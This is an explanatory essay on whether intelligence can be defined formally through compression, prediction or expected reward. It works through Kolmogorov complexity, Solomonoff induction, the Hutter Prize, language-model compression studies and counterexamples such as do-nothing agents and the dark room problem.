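# Defining intelligence by compression and prediction or by what an agent does: the objection that formal definitions admit trivial or useless agents

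## What the dispute is about and the ideas it uses

Psychologists, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence. A few are formal definitions, which treat intelligence as a mathematical quantity determined by a description of a system or its behaviour. Some of these equate intelligence with how well a system compresses data or predicts what comes next, and others with how much reward it earns across a huge range of simulated worlds. Critics object that such definitions count things as intelligent that nobody would call intelligent. Many of them would rather define intelligence by a test, or by how well a creature or machine copes with complicated surroundings.

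*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines the intelligence of an agent, meaning anything that receives observations and chooses actions, as the reward it can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. How simple an environment is depends partly on the machine used to measure simplicity. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, with a suitable choice of machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Either the definition is wrong or the intuition that such an agent has almost no intelligence is wrong, and which one to give up depends largely on what the definition is for.

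### What a definition of intelligence is for

A dictionary definition describes how people use a word, so one clear case where it differs from usage is enough to refute it. Someone who wants to measure intelligence needs a scale, and can accept an absurd case as long as nothing like it is ever measured. An engineer may want a target to build toward, and the danger then is that a machine built to score well will turn out to be the absurd case.

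Legg and Hutter start from definitions that experts have given for human intelligence, want one scale that covers both a fly and a learning algorithm, and describe their goal as building powerful and flexible machines. Because it combines these aims, their definition is open to more kinds of counterexample than a dictionary definition is.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought hard about what happens when a vague concept gives way to an exact one. He called the procedure explication, and in a passage from 1950 that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he described it as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". The old concept is the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. He asked four things of the replacement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, sets out:

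- Similarity: the new concept keeps the uses of the old one that mattered for the purpose at hand.
- Exactness: it has a place in a clear framework, often a mathematical one.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people to state laws, or ties the subject to theories that already work.
- Simplicity: if several candidates do equally well on the other three, take the simplest.

All four come in degrees, and a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. In Carnap's example, everyday speech once counted whales as fish, but biologists found it useful to class them otherwise, and this usefulness outweighed the loss in similarity. He also noticed that many sciences had moved from sorting ("warm") to comparing ("warmer than") to numbers ("25 degrees"). He did not think the last step was always possible. He warned that some psychological concepts might have no adequate numerical replacement, whereas a formal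 definition of intelligence assumes that intelligence has one.

A counterexample need not refute a definition under Carnap's standards. A defender can compare ranking the do-nothing agent as highly intelligent to no longer classifying whales as fish, since both depart from ordinary usage. But biologists gained something by reclassifying whales, and it is hard to see what intelligence researchers would gain by ranking a do-nothing agent near the top.

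The ordinary-language philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing one concept with another is only "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, and that a more exact language shows them to be confusions. That may be right about some problems, but it is less reassuring here, because people who ask whether a machine is intelligent usually want to know something about the machine. They can learn that from a score on a new scale only if the scale keeps enough of the old meaning. Carnap's approach also allows no single correct explicatum, since two replacements for the same concept can coexist for different purposes. His criteria suit theorists best. Brun (2016) describes explication as re-engineering a concept for theoretical purposes and distinguishes it from sharpening a concept for purely practical reasons,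 which is closer to what an examiner does.

A definition of intelligence can be similar to common usage only if there is a common usage. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers, and found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, is related to the agent's success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They grant that it is hard to show that any one definition is objectively correct.

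A fair number of definitions in the collection do not fit Legg and Hutter's sentence. Lewis Terman, who adapted the first modern intelligence test for American use, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, which mentions neither a goal nor an environment. N. E. Haggerty listed sensation, memory, judgement and other faculties. Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. This is an operational definition, one that fixes a term by the procedure used to measure it, in the spirit of the physicist Percy Bridgman's operationalism. Legg and Hutter's sentence is a reasonable reading of what many experts have in common, but they already had a mathematical version of it when they chose it.

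### Agents, environments and programs

In the mathematical version, an environment takes an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is the rule that maps each possible history to the agent's next action.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether none, one or two will come up heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the policy "always guess one" wins half the time and earns an average of 50 cents a round, while "always guess two" earns 25. A cleverer policy counts the heads and changes its guess if the coins look biased. "Do nothing" is also a policy, and a very short one, because it returns the same empty action whatever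 the history.

The framework puts no conditions on how an agent works internally. Legg and Hutter allow a program that prints the digits of a number, a person pushing buttons on a keyboard, or even a function that no computer could calculate. They made the framework this general so that they could compare very different systems on one scale. As a result, even an agent that ignores everything it observes, or one that nobody can run, has to receive a score.

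Here, a program is a string of bits given as input to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine follows a fixed table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. Most Turing machines do one job, but a universal Turing machine can imitate any other if its input includes a description of that machine, much as one laptop can run different software. There are infinitely many universal machines, and the same task may take a short program on one and a long program on another. To measure the length of programs, one must therefore choose a universal machine, which is called the reference machine.

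### Kolmogorov complexity

Formal definitions of intelligence use program length to make "simple" precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. For a string x and a reference machine U,

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x },

where p ranges over programs and l(p) is the length of p.

A string of a trillion zeros would fill a large hard drive if one stored each digit as a character of text, but a very short program can print it by looping a trillion times and printing a zero each time. The number "one trillion" takes 40 bits and the loop takes a few more instructions, so the string's complexity is tiny compared with its length.

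If a fair coin is tossed a trillion times and the results are written as zeros and ones, almost certainly no program that prints the string is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. This is because there are too few short programs to go around. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. A string is incompressible if its shortest program is at least as long as the string itself, and LessWrong's entry on the subject calls this one of the best definitions of randomness so far. High complexity in this sense has nothing to do with depth or interest; a page of static, for example, has more of it than a page of Euclid.

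No program can calculate K for every string. Suppose one could. Somebody could then add a few lines that search for the first string with K above a billion bits and print it. If the whole program were shorter than a billion bits, it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is impossible. If it were longer, the same argument would work with a larger number. Any definition that uses K exactly therefore depends on a quantity that people can only approximate.

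The choice of reference machine matters less than one might fear, at least for long strings. Suppose one switches from machine U to machine V. Since V is universal, there is some program q that makes V imitate U. Put q in front of any program for U, and V will produce the same output. Hence

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + l(q),

and the same argument works in the other direction with a different simulator. The two measures never differ by more than a constant, and the constant does not depend on x. If both simulators take 10,000 bits, the complexity of the trillion coin tosses shifts by at most about one part in a hundred million.

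For short strings, the constant can be far larger than the complexity being measured. One can also design a universal machine on which any chosen string, however irregular, has a program one bit long. Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for "reasonable" machines, but the theorem does not require the machine to be reasonable. Nor does the theorem protect everything built on K. Leike and Hutter point out that for prediction, changing the machine alters the bound on the number of errors only by a constant, but nobody has a comparable theorem for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior. An agent that starts with badly wrong expectations may never try the action that would correct them, so the definition can admit the do-nothing agent.

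### The argument from counterexamples

The objection has the same form whatever the definition:

1. Definition D rates x as intelligent.
2. But x is plainly not intelligent, or is useless.
3. So D is wrong.

Supporters of formal definitions also argue this way. In 1921 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Legg and Hutter ask whether a library, which contains a lot of knowledge, would therefore be intelligent. They also say that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

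A defender can reply in two ways to the objection that Henmon's definition counts a library as intelligent. The first is to deny that it does, because a library holds text, which becomes knowledge only when somebody understands it. This is the easiest reply when it works, because it leaves the definition unchanged. The second, bolder reply is to accept that libraries are a little intelligent, deny that this is absurd, and argue that ordinary usage should change. That change would need a large benefit to justify it, as did the decision to stop calling whales fish.

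One can also repair the definition. Legg and Hutter require that an agent be able to use its knowledge effectively for some purpose, which excludes the library. This keeps little of Henmon's definition, since intelligence now depends mainly on achieving goals rather than having knowledge. Repairs tend to make a definition more complicated, and one has to check the repaired version against the old counterexamples and look for new ones.

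The remaining reply is that the definition states an ideal that real systems approach but never reach. Legg and Hutter defend it with the example of randomness. Mathematicians count an infinite sequence as random if it has no significant regularity, which means that no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, so in practice people run statistical tests. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could build a thoroughly regular sequence that passed. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define the concept cleanly and then look for better tests.

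An ideal of this kind can be unreachable for reasons that no engineering will remove. A predictor is a procedure that gives probabilities for the next symbol of a sequence, and no computable predictor eventually succeeds on every computable sequence. Sterkenburg (2026) explains Hilary Putnam's argument for this in *Solomonoff Induction*: given any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that always continues with a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. An unreachable ideal can still be useful, just as mechanics is useful even though no surface is frictionless. But anyone who appeals to the ideal must assume that it is an ideal *of intelligence*, and the fit between definition and concept is much more disputed for intelligence than for randomness.

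How much these replies help depends on whether the critic relies on trivial or useless agents in the second premise. A trivial agent is a system that a definition rates as intelligent although it does nothing that requires intelligence, such as the do-nothing agent. A useless agent is one that a definition rates as highly intelligent although it can accomplish nothing in practice. The standard example is AIXI, which gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Nobody thinks AIXI would be stupid if it existed, but no computer can run it.

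In Carnap's terms, a trivial agent counts against a definition's similarity to the ordinary concept of intelligence, while a useless agent casts doubt on the definition's fruitfulness, more for engineers than for theorists. It is reasonable to defend AIXI as an ideal, since no real agent is expected to reach the top of an idealised scale. But this defence doesn't explain why a motionless agent should score about as high as AIXI. Banning strange reference machines might remove the motionless agent, but AIXI would still be impossible to run. A lookup table that stored a good response for every possible history would be both trivial, because it only retrieves responses, and useless, because it would be far too large to build for any interesting range of environments.

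## Intelligence as prediction and compression, and what a pure predictor lacks

Some formal definitions of intelligence ignore actions and rate a system by how well it predicts the next symbol in a sequence, or by how small it can make a file without losing any data. These are the same ability, and anyone with a computer can measure it to the byte. But a system can be very good at it without ever taking an action.

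### How a prediction becomes a shorter file

If a predictor gives probability p to the symbol that comes next, the right code can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits. A symbol that was certain to come takes no bits, the result of a fair coin toss takes one, and a one-in-a-thousand event takes about ten.

The usual method is arithmetic coding. Take the line from 0 to 1 and divide it among the possible first symbols, so that each gets a stretch as long as its predicted probability. Keep the stretch that belongs to the symbol that occurs, divide it among the possible second symbols in the same way, and carry on to the end of the file. What remains is a very short stretch, whose length is all the probabilities multiplied together. It takes about −log₂ w bits to name a point inside a stretch of length w, plus a bit or two for rounding, and the name of that point is the compressed file. The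 decoder runs the same predictor, makes the same divisions and reads off the symbols that lead to the point. So the length of the file is

−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

where each term is the cost of one symbol given the symbols before it.

If a predictor gives probability 0.5 to each of eight symbols that occur, the last stretch has length 1/256 and the file takes 8 bits. If it gives them 0.9 each, the stretch has length 0.43 and the file takes about 1.2 bits. If one of those eight symbols had got only 0.1, the file would take about 4.4 bits, and a symbol with probability zero would have no code. A good compressor therefore gives every possible symbol at least a little probability.

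One can also turn a compressor into a predictor by appending each possible next symbol to the text in turn, compressing each version, and halving a symbol's probability for every bit it adds to the compressed length. This works in principle with any ordinary compressor, but the predictions are crude because ordinary compressors round their output to whole bytes.

Developers train language models to lower the average of −log p over the training text, a quantity called log loss or cross-entropy. The lower a model's loss on a text, the more an arithmetic coder using its predictions can compress that text.

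### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that would do about as well as any computable predictor on any sequence. Imagine a universal machine that reads an endless run of fair coin tosses as its program. Solomonoff's probability for a string x is the probability that the output begins with x. A particular program of length l(p) comes up with probability 2^(−l(p)), so

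M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x, leaving out any that merely add bits to a program already in the sum.

We can predict the next symbol by comparing M for the string's two possible continuations. For example, the string so far might be 010101, with only two programs that produce it. A 5-bit program repeats "01" forever, and a 9-bit program prints "010101" followed by only ones. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so the next symbol is 0 with a probability of about 94%. The next symbol then rules out one of the programs. The real sum includes infinitely many programs but works the same way.

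This predictor comes with a guarantee, and the proof is short. Sterkenburg gives it for any mixture of predictors in which predictor i starts with weight wᵢ. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the individual predictors give it. That sum can't be smaller than any one of its terms, so the mixture gives the sequence at least wᵢ times the probability that predictor i gives it. Taking logarithms,

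(bits the mixture needs) − (bits predictor i needs) ≤ −log₂ wᵢ.

This holds for sequences of any length. If a predictor's program takes 1,000 bits and its weight is 2^(−1000), the mixture needs at most 1,000 bits (125 bytes) more than that predictor to encode a file, whether the file is one page or all of Wikipedia. Solomonoff proved a related bound on prediction errors. If a computable random process of complexity K generates the data, the expected total of his predictor's squared errors over an infinite sequence is at most K(ln 2)/2, or about 347 when K is 1,000 bits. Because this total is finite, the errors must approach zero.

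Hilary Putnam's argument that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence implies that no program can be this predictor. Programs can approximate it with estimates that eventually settle on the right probability, but the estimates may rise and fall along the way, and no one can tell at any stage how far off they still are.

Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction gives much guidance even as an ideal to approximate. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation of it under some choice of reference machine and limit on computing time. If intelligence meant closeness to Solomonoff's predictor, any program could count as close until someone fixed the reference machine. Sterkenburg also questions the popular idea that Solomonoff induction shows why simple theories are best. The predictor is reliable because it gives every candidate some weight, and other ways of distributing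 the weights would also work, with different constants in the bound.

### Compression as a test of intelligence

A test on real text avoids these difficulties because it needs no universal predictor and no reference machine beyond an ordinary computer. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney proposed such a test in 1999 to replace the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must tell them apart. He objected that the Turing test depends on the judges and gives no repeatable score. In his test, a compressor uses the machine's predictions to encode English text, and the machine counts as artificially intelligent if the compressed text averages 1.3 bits per character or less.

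The figure comes from experiments on people. Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter and estimated that written English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. In 1978 Cover and King had people bet on the next letter and also got an upper bound of 1.3. Both experiments used an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. The best program that Mahoney tried on text in this form needed 1.87 bits per character, averaged over *Alice in Wonderland*, *Far from the Madding Crowd* and a book on computer speech.

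Mahoney's main argument is that compression is the harder test. His proof treats a person as a probability distribution over replies. An optimal compressor of human conversation would have exactly this distribution, so if it talked by drawing replies at random from its predictions, a judge could do no better than guess whether it was a person.

A machine can pass the Turing test and still be a poor compressor of human answers. If 70% of people give one answer to a question and 30% give another, a machine could always give the more common one. The judge in the proof knows nothing about machines and considers only how likely a person would be to give each reply. Each such question therefore favours the machine by 0.37 bits on average, and after ten of them the judge would typically put the odds at nearly 13 to 1 that the machine is the human. The same machine fails as a compressor because it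 gives probability zero to an answer that 30% of people choose.

The proof holds under its assumptions, but it covers only the optimal compressor. A program that compresses text to 1.3 bits per character predicts about as well as people do when they bet on the next character, which is a lower standard than matching the human distribution exactly. The proof doesn't show that such a program could hold a conversation.

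Mahoney's other arguments concern the knowledge and learning that prediction requires. A predictor completing "roses are r_" can use spelling (a vowel usually follows an initial r), grammar (an adjective is likely), meaning (roses have colours) and fact (roses are red). Mahoney also scrambled a novel by swapping letters within words, whole words or whole phrases. The swaps can be undone, so the scrambled text contains no less information than the original. Compressors did worse on it, and the better ones had been making more use of the original's grammar and meaning. Programs that compressed well also tended to learn from earlier text. The best learner compressed a whole Hardy novel to about 95% of the combined size of its two halves compressed separately.

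Mahoney himself raises the objection that people are intelligent but terrible at compressing files. He answers that decompression needs an exact copy of the predictor that did the compressing, and nobody can copy a brain. That seems right. People compress badly because they can't give the same probabilities twice, and the betting experiments avoid this problem by measuring their predictions directly.

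In the late 1990s, the philosopher Alan Hájek and the computer scientist David Dowe made a more cautious proposal. They kept the Turing test but also required the machine to have a compressed representation of the subject under discussion. They were responding partly to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. A machine that merely stored an answer to every question would fail the added requirement, even if it conversed well. A file compressor that can't hold a conversation is not a counterexample to their proposal, because it would fail the Turing test.

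Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, started a cash prize in 2006 based on the idea that compression is closely related to intelligence. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* rewards anyone who compresses enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia, to a size at least 1% smaller than the previous winner did. The winner receives the percentage improvement times €500,000. The decompression program counts towards the total size, since otherwise a contestant could store the text inside it. Entries must run in about 50 hours and use no more than 10 gigabytes of memory.

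As of April 2026 the record was 110,793,128 bytes, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024 with fx2-cmix. It beat the previous record by 1.59% and earned them €7,950. At least one newer submission, *cmix-obias*, had appeared by August 2026, so the record may have been broken.

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same file without the prize's limits on hardware. The familiar program gzip compresses the file to 323 million bytes. The leader in March 2026 compressed it to 107 million, and by November, according to Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, cmix-neif 2.0 had reached 89.35 million. It ran for about two days on four processor cores.

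### What language models show

Large language models are a better test of the connection between compression and intelligence than file compressors, because people can also ask them questions. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) combined language models with an arithmetic coder to compress text, images and sound in 2,048-byte pieces. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, compressed the same patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%.

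A model that was trained mostly on text and compresses images better than PNG has learned something more general than English. But these figures don't include the model's size. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, about 140 times the size of enwik9. The Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompressor, so an entry that used Chinchilla would be far larger than the file it compressed. Delétang and colleagues also trained small models on Wikipedia alone. These beat gzip on Wikipedia even with their parameters counted, but they compressed images and audio poorly.

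Whether to count the parameters depends on what one wants to measure. They can be left out when measuring how much a system can do now, because its knowledge is part of that ability, just as a doctor's training is part of their ability to diagnose. But if the aim is to measure how well the system learns, any knowledge that came from outside should be counted.

The compressor in Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) predicts text with a neural network of 163 million parameters, but the compressed file contains only a small starter network of 4.33 megabytes. The full network keeps learning as it compresses Wikipedia, and the decompressor repeats exactly the same learning, so the trained network doesn't have to be stored. The total size, including the starter network, was 105,388,353 bytes, the best result on Mahoney's benchmark for any program whose only predictor is a neural network. A larger starter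 network predicted the text better and cut the compressed text to 99.17 megabytes, but its added size made the total larger. Compression and decompression each took more than a week on two Nvidia B200 processors. The twelve programs ranked above it in November 2026 all combined a neural network with hand-built models.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether language models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. They compared the scores of about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics with the number of bits per character each model needed to compress text in each of these areas. They used recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Average scores rose almost linearly as the number of bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

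The correlation is impressive, but all the models had much the same design and had been trained only to predict text, so it doesn't show how a very different kind of predictor would score if it compressed text equally well. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024. Since then, developers have relied more and more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers instead of good predictions of text. That would probably raise exam scores without improving compression, and so weaken the correlation.

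In *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Haddadi and Teahan (2026) found that a language model compressed unstructured English less than half as well as plain English in the worst case, while traditional methods did about equally well on all the texts. The model had worse compression ratios on some datasets than on others even though it modelled them more accurately. A ratio also depends on how much redundancy the text contains, which is a reason not to compare ratios across different texts. Haddadi and Teahan judge current language models highly impractical for compression because they take too long to run and use too many resources.

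Some researchers go further than Huang and colleagues and suggest that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that they do not, because training on log loss makes a model fit the probabilities in its training text and does not weight programs by their length. They accept that a network may learn algorithms during training.

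Their experiment tests language models against the bound on mixtures. If a predictor is a mixture that includes a simple code with weight 0.10, it never needs more than −log₂ 0.10 = 3.32 bits beyond what that code needs. The simple code in the experiment predicts each digit from how often it has come up so far. They gave 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, streams of digits drawn from a fixed class of about 178,000 programs. All 26 exceeded the limit. After 24 symbols, the best model had used 4.5 bits more than the simple code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

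The three models nearest the limit fell at most 7 to 13 bits behind over 256 symbols. A true mixture could do the same if it gave the code a weight between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 8,000. The other models kept falling further behind, which a mixture containing the code would not do. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that ordinary language models in general do not behave like such mixtures, but weaker evidence that the best few do not. It included no frontier models, and Zenil and colleagues classify the newest of these as hybrids that are no longer purely statistical.

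The result shows less about intelligence than the title might suggest. Zenil and colleagues fix a class of programs and a comparison code, which gives the claim the precision Sterkenburg found missing and makes it possible for the claim to be false. But a system can fail to approximate Solomonoff induction and still solve hard problems, as people do. The result bears on how intelligent the models are only if intelligence is defined as closeness to that ideal.

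### Identical, sufficient or necessary

"Compression is intelligence" can mean that the two are the same thing, that enough compression guarantees intelligence, or that intelligence requires compression. The first claim is the strongest because it implies the other two. The Hutter Prize is based only on the claim that compressing well is "closely related" to acting intelligently, which is compatible with any of the three.

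The claim that good compression is sufficient for intelligence is the most vulnerable to counterexamples. In May 2009, Alexander Rhatushnyak's program decomp8 compressed the first 100 million bytes of Wikipedia to about 1.28 bits per character, below Mahoney's threshold of 1.3. The comparison is rough because Wikipedia files are full of repetitive markup, while Mahoney's figure is for plain prose. Still, if crossing such a threshold made a program intelligent, we would expect the first program that crossed it to do something besides compress files, and nobody suggested that decomp8 could.

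A defender could set the line lower, but the Hutter Prize rules would still let contestants tune a compressor to this one file, even if it fails on any other input. The notes to *fx2-cmix* list a transformation specific to Wikipedia and a new order for the articles among the main changes from the previous winner. A rule that describes how Wikipedia lays out its articles might take a few hundred bytes and save many thousands, but a person, not the program, noticed the pattern. Counting the size of the program stops contestants from hiding the text in it, but they can still build in their own insight.

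Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries overfit the file, although the older PAQ8 family apparently doesn't. Fraser also asks whether a system with a better score is really more "intelligent". A defender of compression can fix the overfitting by testing on text written after the contestants finished their programs, much as Huang and colleagues did.

Even with new text to compress, a file compressor would have no goals and no choices to make. A program trained on millions of chess games between beginners that predicted their moves perfectly would give a high probability to a blunder whenever a beginner would blunder. If it played by choosing the most probable move, it would lose like a beginner. The program may well contain the information needed to play better, since its predictions in effect reflect what beginners overlook, but the prediction task doesn't require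 it to find winning moves. Legg and Hutter's informal definition is about achieving goals, so by that definition the program has at most an ingredient of intelligence.

A defender of sufficiency can accept this and say that intelligence is prediction, and that wanting things is something else. This is somewhat plausible, since we wouldn't call a brilliant physicist less intelligent for losing all interest in physics. But we judge that the physicist could still solve the problems if asked, whereas the chess predictor can't play well when asked unless somebody adds a missing part.

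The claim that intelligence requires compression is more defensible than the claim that compression is sufficient for intelligence. Anything that handles situations it has never met must have picked up regularities from the ones it has met, and regularities are what make data compressible. The only alternative seems to be a lookup table, which would be far too large to build. This reasoning underlies Dowe and Hájek's extra requirement.

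An intelligent system may not need to be good at *lossless* compression, which is what the tests measure. A careful driver predicts whether the child on the pavement will step into the road and ignores the pattern of leaves on the trees. The driver would be bad at compressing video, because the leaves take up far more bits than the child, and lossless compression counts every bit equally, whether or not it matters to anyone. Intelligence plausibly requires good prediction of whatever bears on one's goals, and one can't say what that is without mentioning the goals. If that is right, good lossless compression is neither sufficient for intelligence nor strictly necessary, although a very good score on varied new text is still decent evidence of abilities that intelligence involves.

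### The dark room

Suppose we give the predictor a body and let it act, but its only aim is still to predict well. It can then improve its score either by learning more about the world or by moving to a part of the world that is easier to predict.

An empty, unlit, silent room is very easy to predict. If each moment's observation is "dark" with a probability close to 1, the surprise, −log₂ p, is close to zero, and almost nothing outside the room is as predictable. The dark room problem is that an agent that cares only about avoiding surprise should therefore enter such a room and stay there. This is a stronger counterexample than the file compressor, because the agent takes actions and has something like a goal. It will soon starve, yet a definition that equated intelligence with success at minimising surprise would rate it near the top.

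The problem arose as an objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things act to keep their surprise low. Surprise here means −log p, where p is the probability of what reaches the creature's senses, according to its own model of the world. (In the theory, they do this by minimising free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise and is easier to calculate.) Critics pointed out that people don't seek out dark rooms and stay in them.

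Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on an agent's model, and that evolution has built expectations into ours. Humans expect to be warm, fed and among other people, so a dark room is very surprising to them, though it may be just what an animal adapted to caves expects.

Suppose a creature's model gives probability 0.99 to being well fed in any given hour and 0.01 to being hungry. An hour of hunger then produces 6.6 bits of surprise. If a busy street has food but produces 3 bits of surprise an hour through unpredictable sights, the street is less surprising than the dark room once hunger sets in, so the creature goes out.

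This answers the charge that Friston's theory predicts something absurd about people, but it creates a serious problem for defining intelligence by prediction alone. An ordinary predictor learns from what happens to it. After a week of hunger it would predict more hunger, hunger would no longer surprise it, and it would be comfortable in the dark room again. So the expectation of food has to persist despite the evidence. A belief that isn't revised in light of contrary evidence, and that makes the creature change the world to fit it, functions as a desire. Friston, Thornton and Clark have reintroduced goals and called them expectations. That may be a good theory of goals, but it means that the recluse and the forager differ in their fixed expectations, and neither has to be the better learner.

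The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes a different remedy, rewarding an agent for improving its predictions. An agent in a dark room already predicts perfectly, so it cannot improve, and a screen full of static never becomes more predictable. But the agent would be rewarded for studying a foreign language if it needed 3 bits to encode each letter last week and needs only 2 this week. This gives the agent a reason to leave the room without building in a particular expectation about food, and it resembles curiosity. However, a purely curious agent has no reason to eat except that it must stay alive to keep learning.

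### Adding a planner

Many researchers who think that prediction is the core of intelligence would say that the predictor in the dark room should only forecast, and that a planner should choose the actions. The planner lists possible courses of action, uses the predictor to forecast the result of each, scores the results against some goal and takes the best. With a planner, the program that predicts beginners' chess moves can look for moves that a beginner will probably answer with a blunder. AIXI is Solomonoff induction with a planner added.

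If the planner is simple, nearly all the intelligence of the combined system comes from the predictor, and compression is a good measure of the hard part. A planner can be very simple in principle, since it only has to try every plan, but in practice there are too many to try. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-step plans, and a planner that checked a billion of them a second would need over three thousand years. Finding a good plan without checking most of the bad ones takes skill, which a compression score doesn't measure directly.

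Predicting what one will see also differs from predicting what one's own actions will cause. A predictor that has watched a farm for years without acting on it will have learned that the sun rises soon after the cock crows, and it can use this regularity to compress its record of the farm. A planner that took the crowing to be the cause would try to bring on an early sunrise by waking the cock. Trying this once at midnight would correct the mistake, but a system that only compresses the record does not act on the farm and so never runs the experiment.

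## Whether a long random program would count as intelligent

Good predictors and planners tend to be complicated, and brains are even more complicated. One might therefore measure a system's intelligence by how much algorithmic information (also called Kolmogorov complexity) it contains rather than by what it achieves. Its intelligence would then be the length of the shortest program that reproduces it.

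Few people, if any, defend the definition in such a simple form. But some arguments about the limits of machines rely on something like it, and a theorem about prediction seems at first to support it.

### Why a powerful predictor must be complex

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) studies predictors that name the next symbol, 0 or 1, instead of giving probabilities. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it, however much time and memory it uses. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more.

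Like Putnam's argument against computable predictors, the proof uses a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of the one predicted. If the predictor starts by predicting 0 and then always predicts that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is 101010…, and every prediction is wrong. Legg adds a measurement of how complex the sequence is.

A program for that sequence needs only the predictor and a few instructions that run it and flip its answer. Suppose those instructions take 100 bits. A predictor of 1,000 bits fails on some sequence whose complexity is at most 1,100 bits. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must itself have a complexity above 999,900 bits, because the sequence that defeats it has a complexity above a million.

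Giving probabilities instead doesn't help much, as Putnam's argument showed. Counting running time or memory as part of complexity doesn't help either, since flipping one bit takes almost no extra time or memory. Legg also extends the result to agents that seek reward. They have to predict which actions will bring reward, so very powerful computable agents must be complex too. One could easily infer from this that their complexity is what makes them powerful.

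### Two equally complex programs

Legg also proves that a complexity only slightly above n is enough, and the predictor in this proof shows what is wrong with that step. It stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that produce symbols forever. To predict the symbol after the first k, it runs all programs of at most n bits side by side until h of them have produced k + 1 symbols. It then picks one that matches the k symbols seen so far and copies its next symbol. Once k is large enough, only the h endless programs can produce that many symbols. One of them generates the sequence, and the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

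Almost all of this predictor's complexity lies in h, which takes up to n + 1 bits to write down. h can't be compressed by much, because the predictor would then be simpler than Legg's theorem allows. It looks like a series of coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know where it came from.

Replacing h with a number of the same length that really does come from coin tosses gives a program that is just as long and almost certainly about as complex. If the number is too large, the new program will at some point wait forever for symbols that never come. If it is too small, the program stops waiting too early and may never learn the sequences that take longest to compute. So one program learns every sequence up to n bits, while another of the same length and nearly the same complexity may stop predicting altogether.

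The theorem says that this kind of power requires complexity. The definition needs the converse, that complexity brings power, and the converse is false.

### How common complex, useless programs are

Programs are strings, so the earlier count applies to them too, and fewer than 1 in 512 have a description at least ten bits shorter than the program. More than 99.8% of million-bit programs therefore have a complexity within ten bits of their length, so nearly all of them would score at the top for their size under the definition.

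On an ordinary computer, nearly all random million-bit programs would also crash, stop at once or run in a pointless loop. This isn't a theorem, because it depends on the machine. Someone could design a universal machine that ignores most of the programs it receives and plays chess instead. But the million bits would then have nothing to do with the chess, so such a machine doesn't answer the objection to the definition.

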